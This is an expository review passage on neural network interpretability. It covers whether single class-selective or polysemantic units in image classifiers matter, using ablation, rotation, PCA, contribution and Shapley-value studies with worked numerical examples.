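The network correctly identifies every image that shows a single object, using one unit fewer than it has features. However, a picture with both a whale and a lamp produces the same activations as a picture of a tractor. This mistake will be rare if whales and lamps almost never appear together, so superposition suits features that are rare and seldom occur together.

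Both units are polysemantic, since the first responds to whales and tractors and the second to lamps and tractors. Ablating the first unit makes a whale look like an empty picture and a tractor look like a lamp, so accuracy on an equal mix of the three kinds of image falls from 100% to 33%. Yet the unit's score on the class selectivity index that Morcos and colleagues used is only (1 − 0.5) / (1 + 0.5), or 0.33. Ablating a unit with a middling selectivity score can therefore have a large effect, in this case on two unrelated classes.

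One can also ablate a slanted direction. Removing the part of the activations that lies along the diagonal, where both units rise together, turns a tractor's (1, 1) into (0, 0), so the network no longer detects tractors. A whale's (1, 0) becomes (0.5, −0.5), which still gives a whale score of 1, and the network still detects lamps for the same reason. Ablating this combination of units removes one feature without disturbing the others, which ablating either unit alone can't do. But this doesn't work for whales, because the whale direction is the first unit's own axis and removing it damages tractors as well. When directions overlap, removing one feature may disturb others, even if the experimenter has found exactly the right direction.

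### Polysemantic units in trained classifiers

In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) studied a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. They found that unit 1660 in the last convolutional layer responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflowers.

To check whether unit 1660 was responding to two separate things or to one property that people find hard to name, Hesse and colleagues estimated how much each unit in the previous layer contributed to it when the image showed a clock and when it showed a cauliflower. The two sets of contributions had a cosine similarity of 0.47, where 1 would mean that the unit drew on the same inputs in the same proportions. They treat anything below 0.5 as polysemantic. They chose that cut-off by hand, but nearly all the pairs of classes below it were also far apart in meaning according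 to WordNet, a database of how words are related.

They then split the unit. One copy kept its connections except those that mainly served cauliflowers, and another kept all except those that mainly served clocks. Both copies contain the connections that belong to neither, so a third copy holds only those and enters with a minus sign:

(clock + other) + (cauliflower + other) − other = the original unit

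The network's output stays the same. Across all the polysemantic units that Hesse and colleagues found in the layer, the two main copies averaged 114% and 125% of the original activation for their own class, and −9% and −21% for the other's class. These units seem to add two detectors that are already largely separate in the earlier layer.

The search covered only units that supplied more than 3% of the evidence for each of two classes in at least three-quarters of the training images, so it can't show how common polysemantic units are. Hesse and colleagues also didn't ablate unit 1660. But since the unit regularly supplies a sizeable share of the evidence for each class, zeroing it would remove evidence for both clocks and cauliflowers, as in the example with whales and tractors.

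Hesse and colleagues point out that a unit might respond to several concepts even without superposition. A network could have enough units for all its concepts and still store them along directions that don't align with individual units.

The distribution of polysemantic units across a network is less clear. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) report that these units are more common in the last stage of a 50-layer ResNet than in the stage before. They took the 50 image patches that most activated each unit and scored how well the patches separated into groups with different classes and names. One unit's patches were 54% column-like structures and 46% foliage.

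The trend with depth needs a better test, however, because there are reasons to doubt the score. Rankings based on 40 patches correlated only 0.42 with rankings based on 50. One of the score's three parts also compares the groups with what remains after randomly rotating the space in which the researchers compared the patches. Rotation doesn't change the distances between patches, so it can't break up the groups or provide the intended baseline.

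### Units against random directions

If a concept can lie along any direction, the axes of single units might be no more meaningful than any others. Bau and colleagues took this as their default hypothesis and tested it by rotating AlexNet's fifth layer. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%, which was evidence against the hypothesis. When they moved the axes gradually from the original units to random mixtures, the number fell as the rotation increased. Their network was trained to classify scenes from Places205. Zhou and colleagues later found a large drop after full rotation in AlexNets trained on Places365 and ImageNet too.

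A common explanation is that each unit replaces negative values with zero. Because this step works on one unit at a time, it treats the units' axes differently from all others, which can lead training to line features up with them. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) mention this explanation in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* and offer a more formal argument for it.

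Zhou and colleagues adapted the rotation test, which concerns what units match, to test what a network needs to stay accurate. They rotated a layer's activations, set one of the new coordinates to zero, rotated back and measured accuracy. This removes a random direction and leaves the rest of the layer intact. They did this in the fifth layer of AlexNet and the last stage of an 18-layer ResNet.

Removing a unit did more damage to its worst-hit class than removing a random direction did. It also reduced overall accuracy more, but the difference was so small that the researchers magnified the scale of their plots 1,000 times to make it visible. Unit axes thus matter more than random directions mostly for particular classes, which is consistent with the rest of their results.

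A rotation doesn't change the sum of a layer's squared activations, so the average random direction carries as much activity as the average unit, and the smaller class drops can't come from removing less on average. But some units are much more active than others, while random mixtures of 256 units all have similar activity. The most damaging units might stand out partly because they are more active. Comparing units with equally active random directions would control for this.

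Random directions are also a weak baseline. In a random mixture of 256 units, a typical weight is about 1/16 of the direction's length, so a unit that responds to dogs contributes little, and the other 255 obscure it. Doing better than such mixtures doesn't show that units are the best directions available. The comparison also doesn't settle whether a network with unselective units has selective directions that combine several units, which Leavitt and Morcos checked in their later training experiments.

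### Directions fitted to the activations

Principal component analysis is a standard way to find better directions. It takes the activations for many images and finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. These directions form a new set of axes for the layer, ordered by how much variation each accounts for.

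Dey, Taylor and colleagues, in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, compared these components with units in every layer of AlexNet. In the first fully connected layer, which has 4,096 units, 42 components accounted for 80% of the variance in the activations. Matching that with single units would require the 2,782 that vary most. Someone who can study only a few dozen directions would therefore see most of the layer's variation by studying components, but only a small part by studying units.

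Components were bound to account for at least as much variance as the same number of units, since the method picks the directions that account for the most, but the size of the gap is still informative. If the units varied independently, the components would be the units themselves and there would be no gap. Instead, about 1% of the possible directions account for four-fifths of the variance, so large numbers of units vary together.

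High variance doesn't prove that the network uses a direction, so Dey and colleagues also ran cumulative ablations. They removed components or units in order of variance, starting with the largest, and measured accuracy on ImageNet. In most layers, accuracy fell faster when they removed components than when they removed units, which shows that the high-variance components matter to the classifier. But each of the first components accounts for far more variance than any single unit, so the results don't show whether a component matters more than a group of units with the same total variance.

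The third comparison was a study with 22 people. For each component or unit, Dey and colleagues lined up image patches from low to high along its axis. Participants saw this sequence next to a shuffled version and had to pick the one that changed smoothly. On average, they did better with components than with units in every AlexNet layer, and the difference was largest in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers. Participants only had to see an orderly change, whereas a label such as "bed unit" requires naming what is changing, so a component could do well here without matching any single concept.

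Klindt and colleagues also found directions that were easier to interpret than units. They clustered the activations of an early layer in a 50-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and used the centre of each cluster as a direction. They scored each direction by using another network to measure the average similarity of the five images that activated it most. The 256 directions scored higher than 256 units, and higher than principal components. The result held when the researchers used only the less interpretable half of the units, or only the more interpretable half.

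The method and score favour clustering to some extent, because a cluster is a group of images that produce similar activations in the layer, and the score is higher for directions whose top images look similar. Clustering's advantage over units was largest when Klindt and colleagues judged similarity by colour and smaller when they judged it by what the image showed. They chose an early layer because their score agreed best with human judgments there. The result is therefore weakest for objects and scenes, the focus of most of the dispute about selective units.

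Units can beat random directions even when better directions exist. In the example with two units, whales and lamps lie along the units' axes and tractors lie along the diagonal. A random line through the same plane would probably match none of the three, so the units would win a rotation test. A search for the best direction for tractors would still find one better than either unit. Net2Vec's results for AlexNet are similar. Single units with a high IoU for a concept tend to get large weights, but the full combination usually does better than any of them.

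### Removing units by what they contribute together

A unit can be very active without helping the network reach its answer. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) therefore analyses units' contributions instead of their activations. For each image, it estimates how much every unit in a layer adds to or subtracts from the score of the network's top class. The estimates add up to that score. For example, a unit that responds strongly to water might subtract a lot from the score when the top class is a desert animal.

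They did this for 50,000 ImageNet images and several layers of a 50-layer ResNet. In every layer, most of the contributions came from a smaller share of the units than most of the activations did, and that share shrank with depth. So a single decision depends on fairly few units, but different classes draw on different ones. When Melander and colleagues averaged over each class and applied principal component analysis, contributions needed more components than activations to reach 95% of the variance. The 42 components in AlexNet may therefore understate how many directions a classifier uses, although the two results come from different networks and measurements.

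The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on the contributions. Each entry in its dictionary, called a mode, is a set of units that tend to contribute together. The autoencoder was trained without class labels, but its modes matched the ImageNet classes more closely than single units did. They also matched the classes more closely than modes learned from activations did, especially in the middle layers.

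Melander and colleagues tested the modes by ablating the units with the largest weights in the modes most correlated with a class. For the black widow spider, removing 2% of the units in a layer greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only the selected units gave a network that could accurately classify black widows and nothing else. Across all 1,000 classes, modes learned from contributions gave better targets for ablation than modes learned from activations, and eliminating a class required removing fewer units.

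This experiment suggests that a class depends on a small group of units, and that the units' contributions identify this group better than their responses do. Because it removes whole units, it doesn't show that ablating directions that combine several units works better. Zhou et al. and Bau et al. had found such groups of units by ablating units one at a time and ranking them by the damage. Melander et al. compared their modes with activation modes but not with that direct search, so it is unclear whether using their modes identifies better groups or only takes less computation.

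### Selective units in larger networks

Most of the evidence in this dispute comes from networks that are small by current standards. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) found that as networks grow, a shrinking share of the units becomes more selective and the rest become less so. This matters to the dispute because the case for studying single units would get stronger over time if selective units became more common in larger networks.

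They studied transformers, which cut an image into patches and alternate between exchanging information among patches and processing each patch separately. Their units are the neurons in the layers that process patches separately. Dravid and colleagues looked for "Rosetta" units, which behave alike in independently trained networks. They ran the same 50,000 images through two networks and correlated every unit in one with every unit in the other. Two units counted as a match if each was the one most correlated with the other.

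The vision models had between about 40,000 and 600,000 units. The number of Rosetta units grew in proportion to the total number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a network with 15 times as many units has about 5 times as many Rosetta units, so their share of the network is about a third of what it was in the smaller one. Untrained networks had very few Rosetta units and no such trend, so the growth isn't a by-product of having more units to match.

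To explain the pattern, the researchers assume that a network always has more features than units and that a few features are far more important than the rest. The feature of rank r has importance r^(−β), with β greater than 1. Let s be how cleanly a single unit isolates a feature, with s = 0 for a feature that the units only carry mixed up with others. The network divides a fixed budget of isolation, proportional to its number of units N, so as to maximise

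Σ r^(−β) × log(1 + s_r)

The logarithm means that cleaning up a badly mixed feature helps more than further cleaning an already clean one. The best division gives

s_r = (r₀ / r)^β − 1

for features more important than a cut-off rank r₀, and zero for the others. The cut-off grows as N^(1/β). With β = 2, a network with four times as many units isolates twice as many features, so the isolated features occupy half the share of units they did before. The features that were already isolated become cleaner, because r₀ has grown while their rank has stayed the same. Meanwhile, the network packs a growing number of less important features into the remaining units.

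Dravid and colleagues tested this prediction on OpenCLIP, a family of models that learn to match images with captions. They showed a language model, GPT-5.4, the 20 images that most activated each unit and asked whether the responses reflected one coherent visual feature. The share of units judged coherent rose with model size among Rosetta units and fell among the others. This fits the theory, but because the theory assumes superposition, the result is only indirect evidence that superposition is the cause.

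They also tested how selective one unit could be in a language model called Pythia, using a single Rosetta unit to pick out JavaScript from a collection of code in several programming languages. The unit's F1 score was 0.98, where 1 means selecting all the JavaScript and nothing else. A unit that also activated on JavaScript but had no counterpart in the other model scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for a random selection. Single units can thus be very accurate detectors even in large models. These experiments measured what the units respond to, but did not test how much worse the models would perform without them.

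## Which property of a unit predicts the damage

The two sides of the classifier debate often measured selectivity differently. In 2014, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues judged a unit by the 60 images that activated it most, while Morcos and colleagues used an index that compares average activations over all the images. A unit can score high on one measure and low on the other, so whether selective units matter depends partly on which measure is used.

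### Several scores for the same unit

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs...*, compared these measures directly. They ran the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that an AlexNet classified correctly through the network and scored 5,210 units from its last three hidden layers. Besides the selectivity index, they used three main measures:

- Precision is the share of the 60 most activating images that belong to a single class.
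- Recall at perfect precision is the share of a class's images that activate the unit more than any image from another class does.
- Informedness is the share of a class's images above an activation threshold, minus the share of all other images above it. The class and threshold are the ones that make this difference largest.

A perfect detector of one class would score 1 on the selectivity index, on precision, and on recall at perfect precision. By the index, most of the units sampled in layer fc7 were selective, since 1,487 of 2,239 scored above 0.9. Only 14 had precision above 0.9, and no hidden unit had recall at perfect precision above 0.08. The unit that reached 0.08 responds to Monarch butterflies and had an index of 0.90 and a precision of 0.97, but at least one picture of something else activated it more strongly than 92% of the Monarch pictures did.

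Unit 1199 in fc6 also responds to Monarchs, with an index of 0.92. Of the 60 images that activate it most, 59 are Monarchs. But the set contains 1,241 Monarchs, so a threshold at that level excludes 95% of them, and 72 Monarchs don't activate the unit at all. A lower threshold includes more Monarchs but adds far more images from other classes. When Gale and colleagues set each unit's threshold to maximise informedness, at least 96% of the images above it came from other classes for every unit they examined.

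That last figure largely reflects how rare Monarchs are in the dataset. The unit with the highest informedness, another Monarch unit, scored 0.91, so at least 91% of Monarchs and at most 9% of other images exceed its threshold. But the other images outnumber the Monarchs by about 580 to 1, so that 9% could be nearly 65,000 images. Almost any imperfect unit would fail this test for so rare a class. Gale and colleagues are right that the unit can't identify Monarchs alone, but a Monarch is at least ten times as likely as another image to exceed its threshold, which later layers can usefully combine with other evidence.

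The most selective units also differed depending on the score used. Across units, the index had a correlation of 0.38 with precision and only 0.14 with informedness. The hidden unit with the highest index, 0.94, had no more than 11 images from any one class among its top 100. A unit with a high index for one class can also have a nearly equal index for another. In fc7, the average index was 0.848 for a unit's best class and 0.831 for its second best. One unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among its top images was orangutans.

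Human judgment produced yet another result. The researchers generated 100 images that strongly activated each unit and asked people whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of people said yes for 4.3% of the units in the fifth convolutional layer and 3.1% of those in fc6, compared with 59.3% of the output units. People saw dogs in the images for one fifth-layer unit, and the photograph that activated it most was of a flat-coated retriever, but the unit's index was highest for the class "monitor".

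The dog unit also shows a weakness in the stricter measures. They test whether a unit detects a single ImageNet class, so a unit that cleanly detects something broader can fail them. ImageNet divides dogs into more than a hundred breeds, each a separate class, so a flawless dog detector would have low precision and almost no recall at perfect precision for any one breed.

A similar problem affects the test of units that *Network Dissection* had labelled as bus detectors. In a VGG-16 trained on scenes, one such unit was active for 99% of the bus photographs and 49% of the others, and 53 of the 100 photographs that activated it most came from a bus class. Gale and colleagues treat this as poor specificity. But only 300 of the 100,000 photographs belonged to a bus class, so 53 is far above chance, and photographs in other classes may well contain buses.

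### How a high index can go with little damage

An invented example shows why the index can be so generous. Suppose there are 1,000 classes of equal size. A unit fires at strength 10 on 5% of the images in its preferred class and on 0.05% of the images in every other class, and is otherwise at zero. Its average activation is 0.5 for the preferred class and 0.005 for the rest, so

selectivity = (0.5 − 0.005) / (0.5 + 0.005) = 0.98

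Yet the unit misses 95% of its preferred class. About 91% of its firings are on other classes, because there are 999 of them.

Ablating this unit can't do much damage, because setting a unit to zero changes nothing for images on which it was already at zero. Even if the network misclassified every image that activates the unit, accuracy would fall by at most 5 points on the preferred class and 0.055 points overall.

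The same limit applies to real units such as unit 1199, which was at zero for about 83% of the images. Deleting it can't change the network's answer on any of those. Gale and colleagues note that the share of images at or near zero heavily influences the index. A unit can therefore get a high score by being at or near zero for most images, which gives a simple reason why very selective units so often looked unimportant for overall accuracy and why the correlation was sometimes negative.

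### Comparing units within a layer

A unit's position in the network also affects its selectivity and the damage from losing it. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) separated this effect from that of selectivity. They trained small fully connected networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. They averaged each result over 35 or 50 networks with different random starting weights.

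They recorded only whether a unit was on (above zero) or off, and measured selectivity by how much this pattern changed for one class:

selectivity = the largest value, over all classes y, of Σ P(t | y) × log₂[P(t | y) / P(t)]

Here t is either on or off, P(t) is how often the unit is in that state over all images, and P(t | y) is how often it is in that state for class y. If a unit is on for 90% of sevens but only 10% of all digits, the score for sevens is 0.9 × log₂(9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/9), or about 2.5 bits. They also computed each unit's mutual information with the class.

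Amjad and colleagues then ranked the units by each score and ablated them cumulatively, starting from the bottom or the top of the ranking. When they ranked all the units of a network together, the results largely agreed with those of Morcos and colleagues. Removing the units with the least mutual information did more damage than removing random ones. Removing the least selective units did only slightly less damage than removing random ones in some networks, and no less in others.

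When they ranked units within each layer separately, the relationship became positive in ReLU networks, whose units replace negative values with zero. Removing a layer's most selective or informative units generally did more damage than removing random ones, and removing the least selective or informative did less.

This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. The invented numbers below show how it works.

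| Unit | Layer | Selectivity | Accuracy lost when ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | 0.1 | 4 points |
| B | First | 0.2 | 5 points |
| C | First | 0.3 | 6 points |
| D | Second | 0.6 | 1 point |
| E | Second | 0.7 | 2 points |
| F | Second | 0.8 | 3 points |

Within each layer, removing a more selective unit reduces the network's accuracy more. Across all six units, however, the rank correlation between selectivity and accuracy loss is −0.54, because the first-layer units are less selective but removing them reduces accuracy more.

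The real networks had the same structure. First-layer units detected general features that the whole second layer depended on, so they carried little information about any class, but removing them did a lot of damage. In the MNIST networks trained with dropout, most first-layer units had less mutual information than any second-layer unit. Ablating from the bottom of the joint ranking therefore removed nearly the whole first layer before reaching the second.

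Simpson's paradox doesn't fully explain the conflicting results, because Morcos and colleagues found no positive correlation within layers either. Batch normalization, which they used in their convolutional networks, may be one reason. Amjad and colleagues got unclear results when they trained with it, and also when they replaced ReLU with a smooth, S-shaped function. But the Osaka University group still found negative correlations when they deleted units from single layers of AlexNet and VGG-19, which are ReLU networks without batch normalization. The ablation method may also matter, since Amjad and colleagues removed units in groups, which removes redundant copies along with the originals.

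Part of the positive relationship may also come from inactive units. In the third hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, only about 70 of the 250 units were active. Ablating those 70 left the network unable to classify, while ablating the other 180 had almost no effect. An inactive unit has zero selectivity, and removing it does no damage, so a layer with many of them will show a positive relationship even if selectivity makes no difference among the active units. In the second layer of the MNIST networks, where the units were active and informative, the order of removal made little difference.

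### Edges, colours and the stage of training

The general features in early layers can be selective too, though not for classes. A unit in the first layer may respond only to edges at one angle, like the cells that Hubel and Wiesel found in cats. Since photographs of nearly every class contain such edges, the unit's class selectivity will be low.

Ukita (2018) tested orientation-selective units in *Causal importance of orientation selectivity for generalization in image recognition*. According to Amjad and colleagues, ablating these units in the shallow layers of a convolutional network hurt classification more than ablating unselective ones, while ablating units in deeper layers had little overall effect. This fits the negative correlation that Morcos and colleagues found in early layers. The early units that matter most for classification could be highly selective for edges and therefore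 unselective for classes.

Two units with the same tuning can differ in importance if their networks learned from different sequences of images. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* compares a network trained in the standard way with one whose training imitated the development of vision. The researchers ablated first-layer units according to their sensitivity to colour or to fine detail. The choice between removing the least and the most sensitive units mattered more in the developmentally trained network than in the standard one.

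The importance of class-selective units also changes during training. According to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), ablating them in the first epochs reduces accuracy more than ablating them later. Nearly all the other experiments in the debate used fully trained networks, so they would not reveal units that a network needs mainly at the start of training.

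### Units that are both selective and active

Hayne and colleagues asked whether a unit's selectivity predicts damage better when combined with how active the unit is. They tested AlexNet on 50 ImageNet classes, and VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and a 101-layer ResNet on eight. They defined a unit's selectivity for a class, such as the junco (a small bird), as the difference between its average activation for images of that class and its average activation for other images. They defined its magnitude as its average activation over all images.

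One study divided each layer's units into four equal groups by selectivity, then split each group into four by magnitude, giving 16 groups of equal size. It ablated one group at a time and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of the classes.

In all four networks, the group of units that was both the most selective for a class and the most active did the most damage to that class. Its effect was usually far larger than that of neighbouring groups, so damage did not rise steadily with either property. In one AlexNet layer, removing this group pushed the correct class down the ranking by nearly 300 places for photographs of bookcases. For juncos, the fall did not exceed 60 places in any layer. A fall from first place to second is already a mistake, so these figures do not show how much accuracy was lost.

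Ablating other selective groups did little damage in AlexNet and VGG-16. This may be why selectivity alone correlates so weakly with damage, since the correlation averages a few very important units with many unimportant ones. High activity alone was not enough to make units important in these two networks either. In the ResNet and MobileNetV2, more of the other groups mattered, and in MobileNetV2 the most active groups were consistently important.

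Hayne and colleagues' experiment can't cleanly separate selectivity from magnitude. They measured selectivity as a difference in average activation instead of a ratio, which favoured active units even before they sorted by magnitude. A unit that averages 80 for juncos and 20 for other images has a selectivity of 60 on this measure, while one that averages 8 and 2 has a selectivity of 6. The index of Morcos and colleagues would give both units 0.6.

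They did find a clear difference between the information a probe can read from a unit and the information the network uses. Linear probes could identify a class very well from units that responded much more strongly to everything except that class, but ablating those units had no effect on the network's ability to recognise that class.

### The size of the weights

Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, ask what predicts a unit's importance if selectivity doesn't. They point to the summed absolute value of its weights, a measure from pruning research that Zhou and colleagues had also found useful, and suggest that the size of the unit's output may be what matters.

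The size of a single connection's weight does not reliably predict the damage from removing it. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* uses "neuron" to mean one connection weight, so its experiments removed individual connections throughout a network, not whole units. The researchers zeroed connections one at a time, ranked them by the accuracy lost, and compared the top tenth with the tenth that had the largest weights. On CIFAR-10, the two sets overlapped by just over 25%, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The true overlap may be higher, because removing one connection from a large network barely changes accuracy, which makes much of the ranking noise.

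Adding the same small amount to every weight in the largest tenth of the weights lowered an 18-layer ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 45 points, compared with 6 points for a random tenth. But when the researchers removed narrower bands of weights and retrained the network, it recovered almost fully from losing any band within the top tenth except one around the top 0.1%. The paper does not report how much these results vary between runs, so the exact position of that band is uncertain.

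Another reason for caution about weight size is that it can change without affecting the damage. In a ReLU network without batch normalization, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. Ablating the unit also does the same damage as before, even though its average activation and the sum of its incoming weights are both ten times larger. The selectivity index doesn't change, because it is a ratio.

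Weight size and activity can predict damage only if training happens to leave the units of a layer on similar scales. Batch normalization makes the size of the incoming weights even less informative, because the normalization step cancels it. Estimates of how much a unit adds to a class score, like those of Melander and colleagues, avoid the problem because they account for both the unit's activation and its effect on later layers.

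### Overall damage and damage to one class

The evidence suggests that measures of how strongly a unit influences later layers, such as summed weights, predict the loss of overall accuracy better than class selectivity does. Class selectivity may predict some of this loss among units in the same layer of a small ReLU network, but this has not held up in larger classifiers. In early layers, edge selectivity is a better predictor than class selectivity.

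Class selectivity is more useful for predicting damage to particular classes, but it only weakly predicts how much damage removing one unit will do. Barrett and colleagues reported a correlation of about 0.22 in magnitude between a unit's selectivity and the largest accuracy drop in any single class, which would account for roughly 5% of the variation. Some highly selective units were critical to a class, but many were unimportant.

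Predictions are better when units are silenced in groups and the question is which classes will lose accuracy, as Prince and colleagues found with selective units. For face units, the correlation between how strongly a class had activated them and how much accuracy it lost was 0.61 in magnitude. The correlation was the same for two ways of choosing the face units, so the definition of selectivity mattered much less than it did for the single units that Gale and colleagues examined. It was nearly as strong, at 0.60, when Prince and colleagues silenced only the face units in the sixth layer. Silencing the face units in the first five layers sharply reduced the sixth layer's response to faces relative to its response to other categories, which suggests that face units in successive layers work together.

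No score computed from one unit at a time can predict every kind of damage, as an example from Amjad and colleagues shows. Suppose two units are each on for half the images in each of two classes. An image belongs to the first class if exactly one of the units is on, and otherwise to the second. Each unit alone has zero selectivity and zero mutual information with the class, but the two together determine it. If a network relied only on these units, ablating either one would cut its accuracy from 100% to chance, which is 50%.

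## What removing a unit can and cannot show

A unit that carries no information about the class on its own can still be essential, as in the example of two units that determine the class only together. A network may also need what a unit detects and yet perform just as well without that unit. Suppose two units respond identically to cats, either is enough for the network to recognise one, and half the test images show cats. The network still recognises cats after losing one of the units, but can only guess after losing both. The table compares these duplicates with the earlier pair.

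| Units left intact | Accuracy with duplicates | Accuracy with units that work only together |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 100% | 100% |
| One | 100% | 50% |
| Neither | 50% | 50% |

Removing one duplicate leaves accuracy unchanged, while removing both lowers it by 50 points. Someone who tested the units one at a time would conclude that neither matters. For the two units that work only together, removing either one lowers accuracy by 50 points, so the two separate drops add up to twice the accuracy that the pair contributes.

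The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members, avoids both errors. It adds the units one by one in every possible order and averages each unit's effect on accuracy. Whichever duplicate comes first raises accuracy by 50 points and the other adds nothing, so each gets (50 + 0) / 2 = 25 points. In the other pair, the first unit adds nothing and the second adds 50, so each again gets 25. The values always sum to the total gain, but they don't show whether units can replace each other or work only together.

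Even when two units are exact duplicates, removing one is harmless only if the next layer can work with the other alone. Suppose each unit outputs 1 for a cat and 0 otherwise, and the next layer adds the two outputs. If that layer signals a cat when the sum exceeds 0.5, one unit is enough. If the threshold is 1.5, removing either unit makes the network miss every cat, although the remaining unit carries the same information. Amjad and colleagues note that one duplicate can always replace the other if someone adjusts the outgoing weights, but ablation leaves those weights unchanged.

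They preferred cumulative ablation because units can be redundant. In the fourth hidden layer of their CIFAR-10 networks, 100 informative units were enough for full accuracy, yet the networks could still classify until about 250 were removed. A famous unit in a text-prediction network may also be redundant. It tracked whether a text was positive or negative, but ablating it barely affected the network's ability to detect sentiment, as Leavitt and Morcos recount in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020). That result alone doesn't show whether the unit was unused or other units could replace it.

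### Pairs of units in a small network

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, ablated single units and pairs in a network with hidden layers of only 20 and 10 units. The network classified 94.6% of MNIST's test digits correctly. They set a unit's incoming weights to zero, which silenced it completely because the network had no biases. The effects of ablating single units in the first layer varied widely.

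| Unit removed | Overall accuracy drop | Main effect on particular digits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 points | 1, 4, 7 and 9 each lost more than 80 points |
| 3 | 25.4 points | 5 gained 5.7 points |
| 20 | 14.6 points | Some 1s, 6s and 9s became unrecognisable |
| 19 | 11.6 points | Most of the loss was on 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 points | Little change |

Unit 19 seems to represent features of the digit 1. Failing to recognize one digit in ten lowers overall accuracy by only about 10 points, so removing such a unit can't have as large an effect as removing unit 12. Meyes and colleagues note that unit 19 is easy to interpret but no more important overall than other units, which agrees with the findings of Morcos and colleagues.

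Unit 6 was one of four units whose removal barely affected the network's performance. The distribution of these units' incoming weights had also not changed significantly from the random starting values, which is a second reason to think that they do little. In 20 other networks, removing a unit tended to do more damage if its weight distribution had changed more. A small drop in performance is much better evidence that a unit is idle when it is supported by a measurement that doesn't depend on ablation.

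Removing some pairs of units lowers accuracy by more than the two separate removals combined, with the largest excess for units 4 and 16. When Meyes and colleagues removed units 12 and 19 together, the network misclassified more than half of the 6s that it had still recognised when either unit was removed alone. Improvements can also exceed the sum of the separate effects. Removing unit 5 raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 3.14 points and removing unit 10 raised it by 0.45, but removing both raised it by 5.16 instead of the 3.59 that the separate gains add up to.

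Meyes and colleagues interpret the extra losses from removing two units together as redundancy, since one unit still represents the relevant features when the other is gone. But units that carry different information can also produce extra losses. Suppose the network scores the right digit 10 points above the runner-up, and two units that respond to different strokes contribute 6 and 7 points to that lead. Removing either unit leaves a lead of 4 or 3 points, so the answer is still right, but removing both puts the right digit 3 points behind. The excess shows that the units interact, and one would have to compare their activations to tell whether they are duplicates. Meyes and colleagues describe only three of the 190 possible pairs in detail, so it is unclear how common such large excesses are.

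### Removing a quarter of a layer

In a second experiment, Meyes and colleagues removed groups of units with similar weights from each convolutional layer of a VGG-19 trained on ImageNet. Each group contained between 1% and 25% of the layer's units. Removing similar units together should catch some of the duplicates within a layer that single ablations miss.

Removing 10% of a layer did by far the most damage in two of the later layers, 33 and 46. At 25%, some earlier layers also became sensitive, but removing units from layer 40 still had almost no effect. Meyes and colleagues suggest that other units, in the same layer or elsewhere, duplicate what layer 40's units represent. They didn't test this by removing the suspected duplicates too, so layer 40 may instead contribute little.

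The method of removal could also account for some of the differences between layers. The units' weights and biases were set to zero in a network with batch normalization, which could have left those units with a nonzero constant output unless the normalization step was silenced too.

They then retrained the damaged network, keeping the layers before the ablated one frozen. After losing a quarter of the units in layer 33 or 46, the network came within one percentage point of its original top-5 accuracy in a single epoch. When they alternated ablation and retraining until about 80% of a layer's units were gone, it recovered to within 4 points. So a large drop in accuracy after ablation shows that the trained network relies on the missing units, but not that the task requires them, because the remaining units and later layers may be able to learn to compensate.

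### Averaging over partly ablated networks

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied the Shapley value to whole image classifiers. Write V(S) for the network's performance when only the units in the set S work normally and every other unit is fixed at its mean activation. For a network of n units, the value of unit i is

φᵢ = (1/n) × Σ [V(S with i added) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i, |S| is the number of units in S, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The formula averages the unit's contribution over all sets of a given size, then over all sizes.

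Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, has 17,216 convolutional units before its final scores, so nobody could test every set. Ghorbani and Zou estimated the values by sampling:

1. Put the units in a random order and remove them one after another.
2. Record how much performance changes with each removal.
3. When performance falls below a chosen threshold, stop measuring and count all later contributions in that order as zero.
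4. Repeat with new random orders and average each unit's contributions. Stop sampling a unit once it is clear whether it belongs in the top 100.

In a smaller network, concentrating on the undecided units cut the number of samples about tenfold. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.988 with the ranking from the slower method.

Removing the ten units with the highest values lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, and removing the top 30 reduced it to chance. Removing 20 random units made no difference. Many of the top 100 units were in early layers. In the examples Ghorbani and Zou visualised, early units responded to colours or simple textures, and later ones to properties such as how crowded or colourful a picture was. The units that mattered most for overall accuracy therefore don't look like detectors of single classes.

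To find units that mattered for one class, one study used accuracy on that class as the performance measure V and excluded the 20% of units that contributed most to overall accuracy. For carousels, zebras, police vans and dumbbells, removing the top 40 units sharply reduced recognition of the class but left overall accuracy intact. One of the critical units for zebras responded to diagonal stripes.

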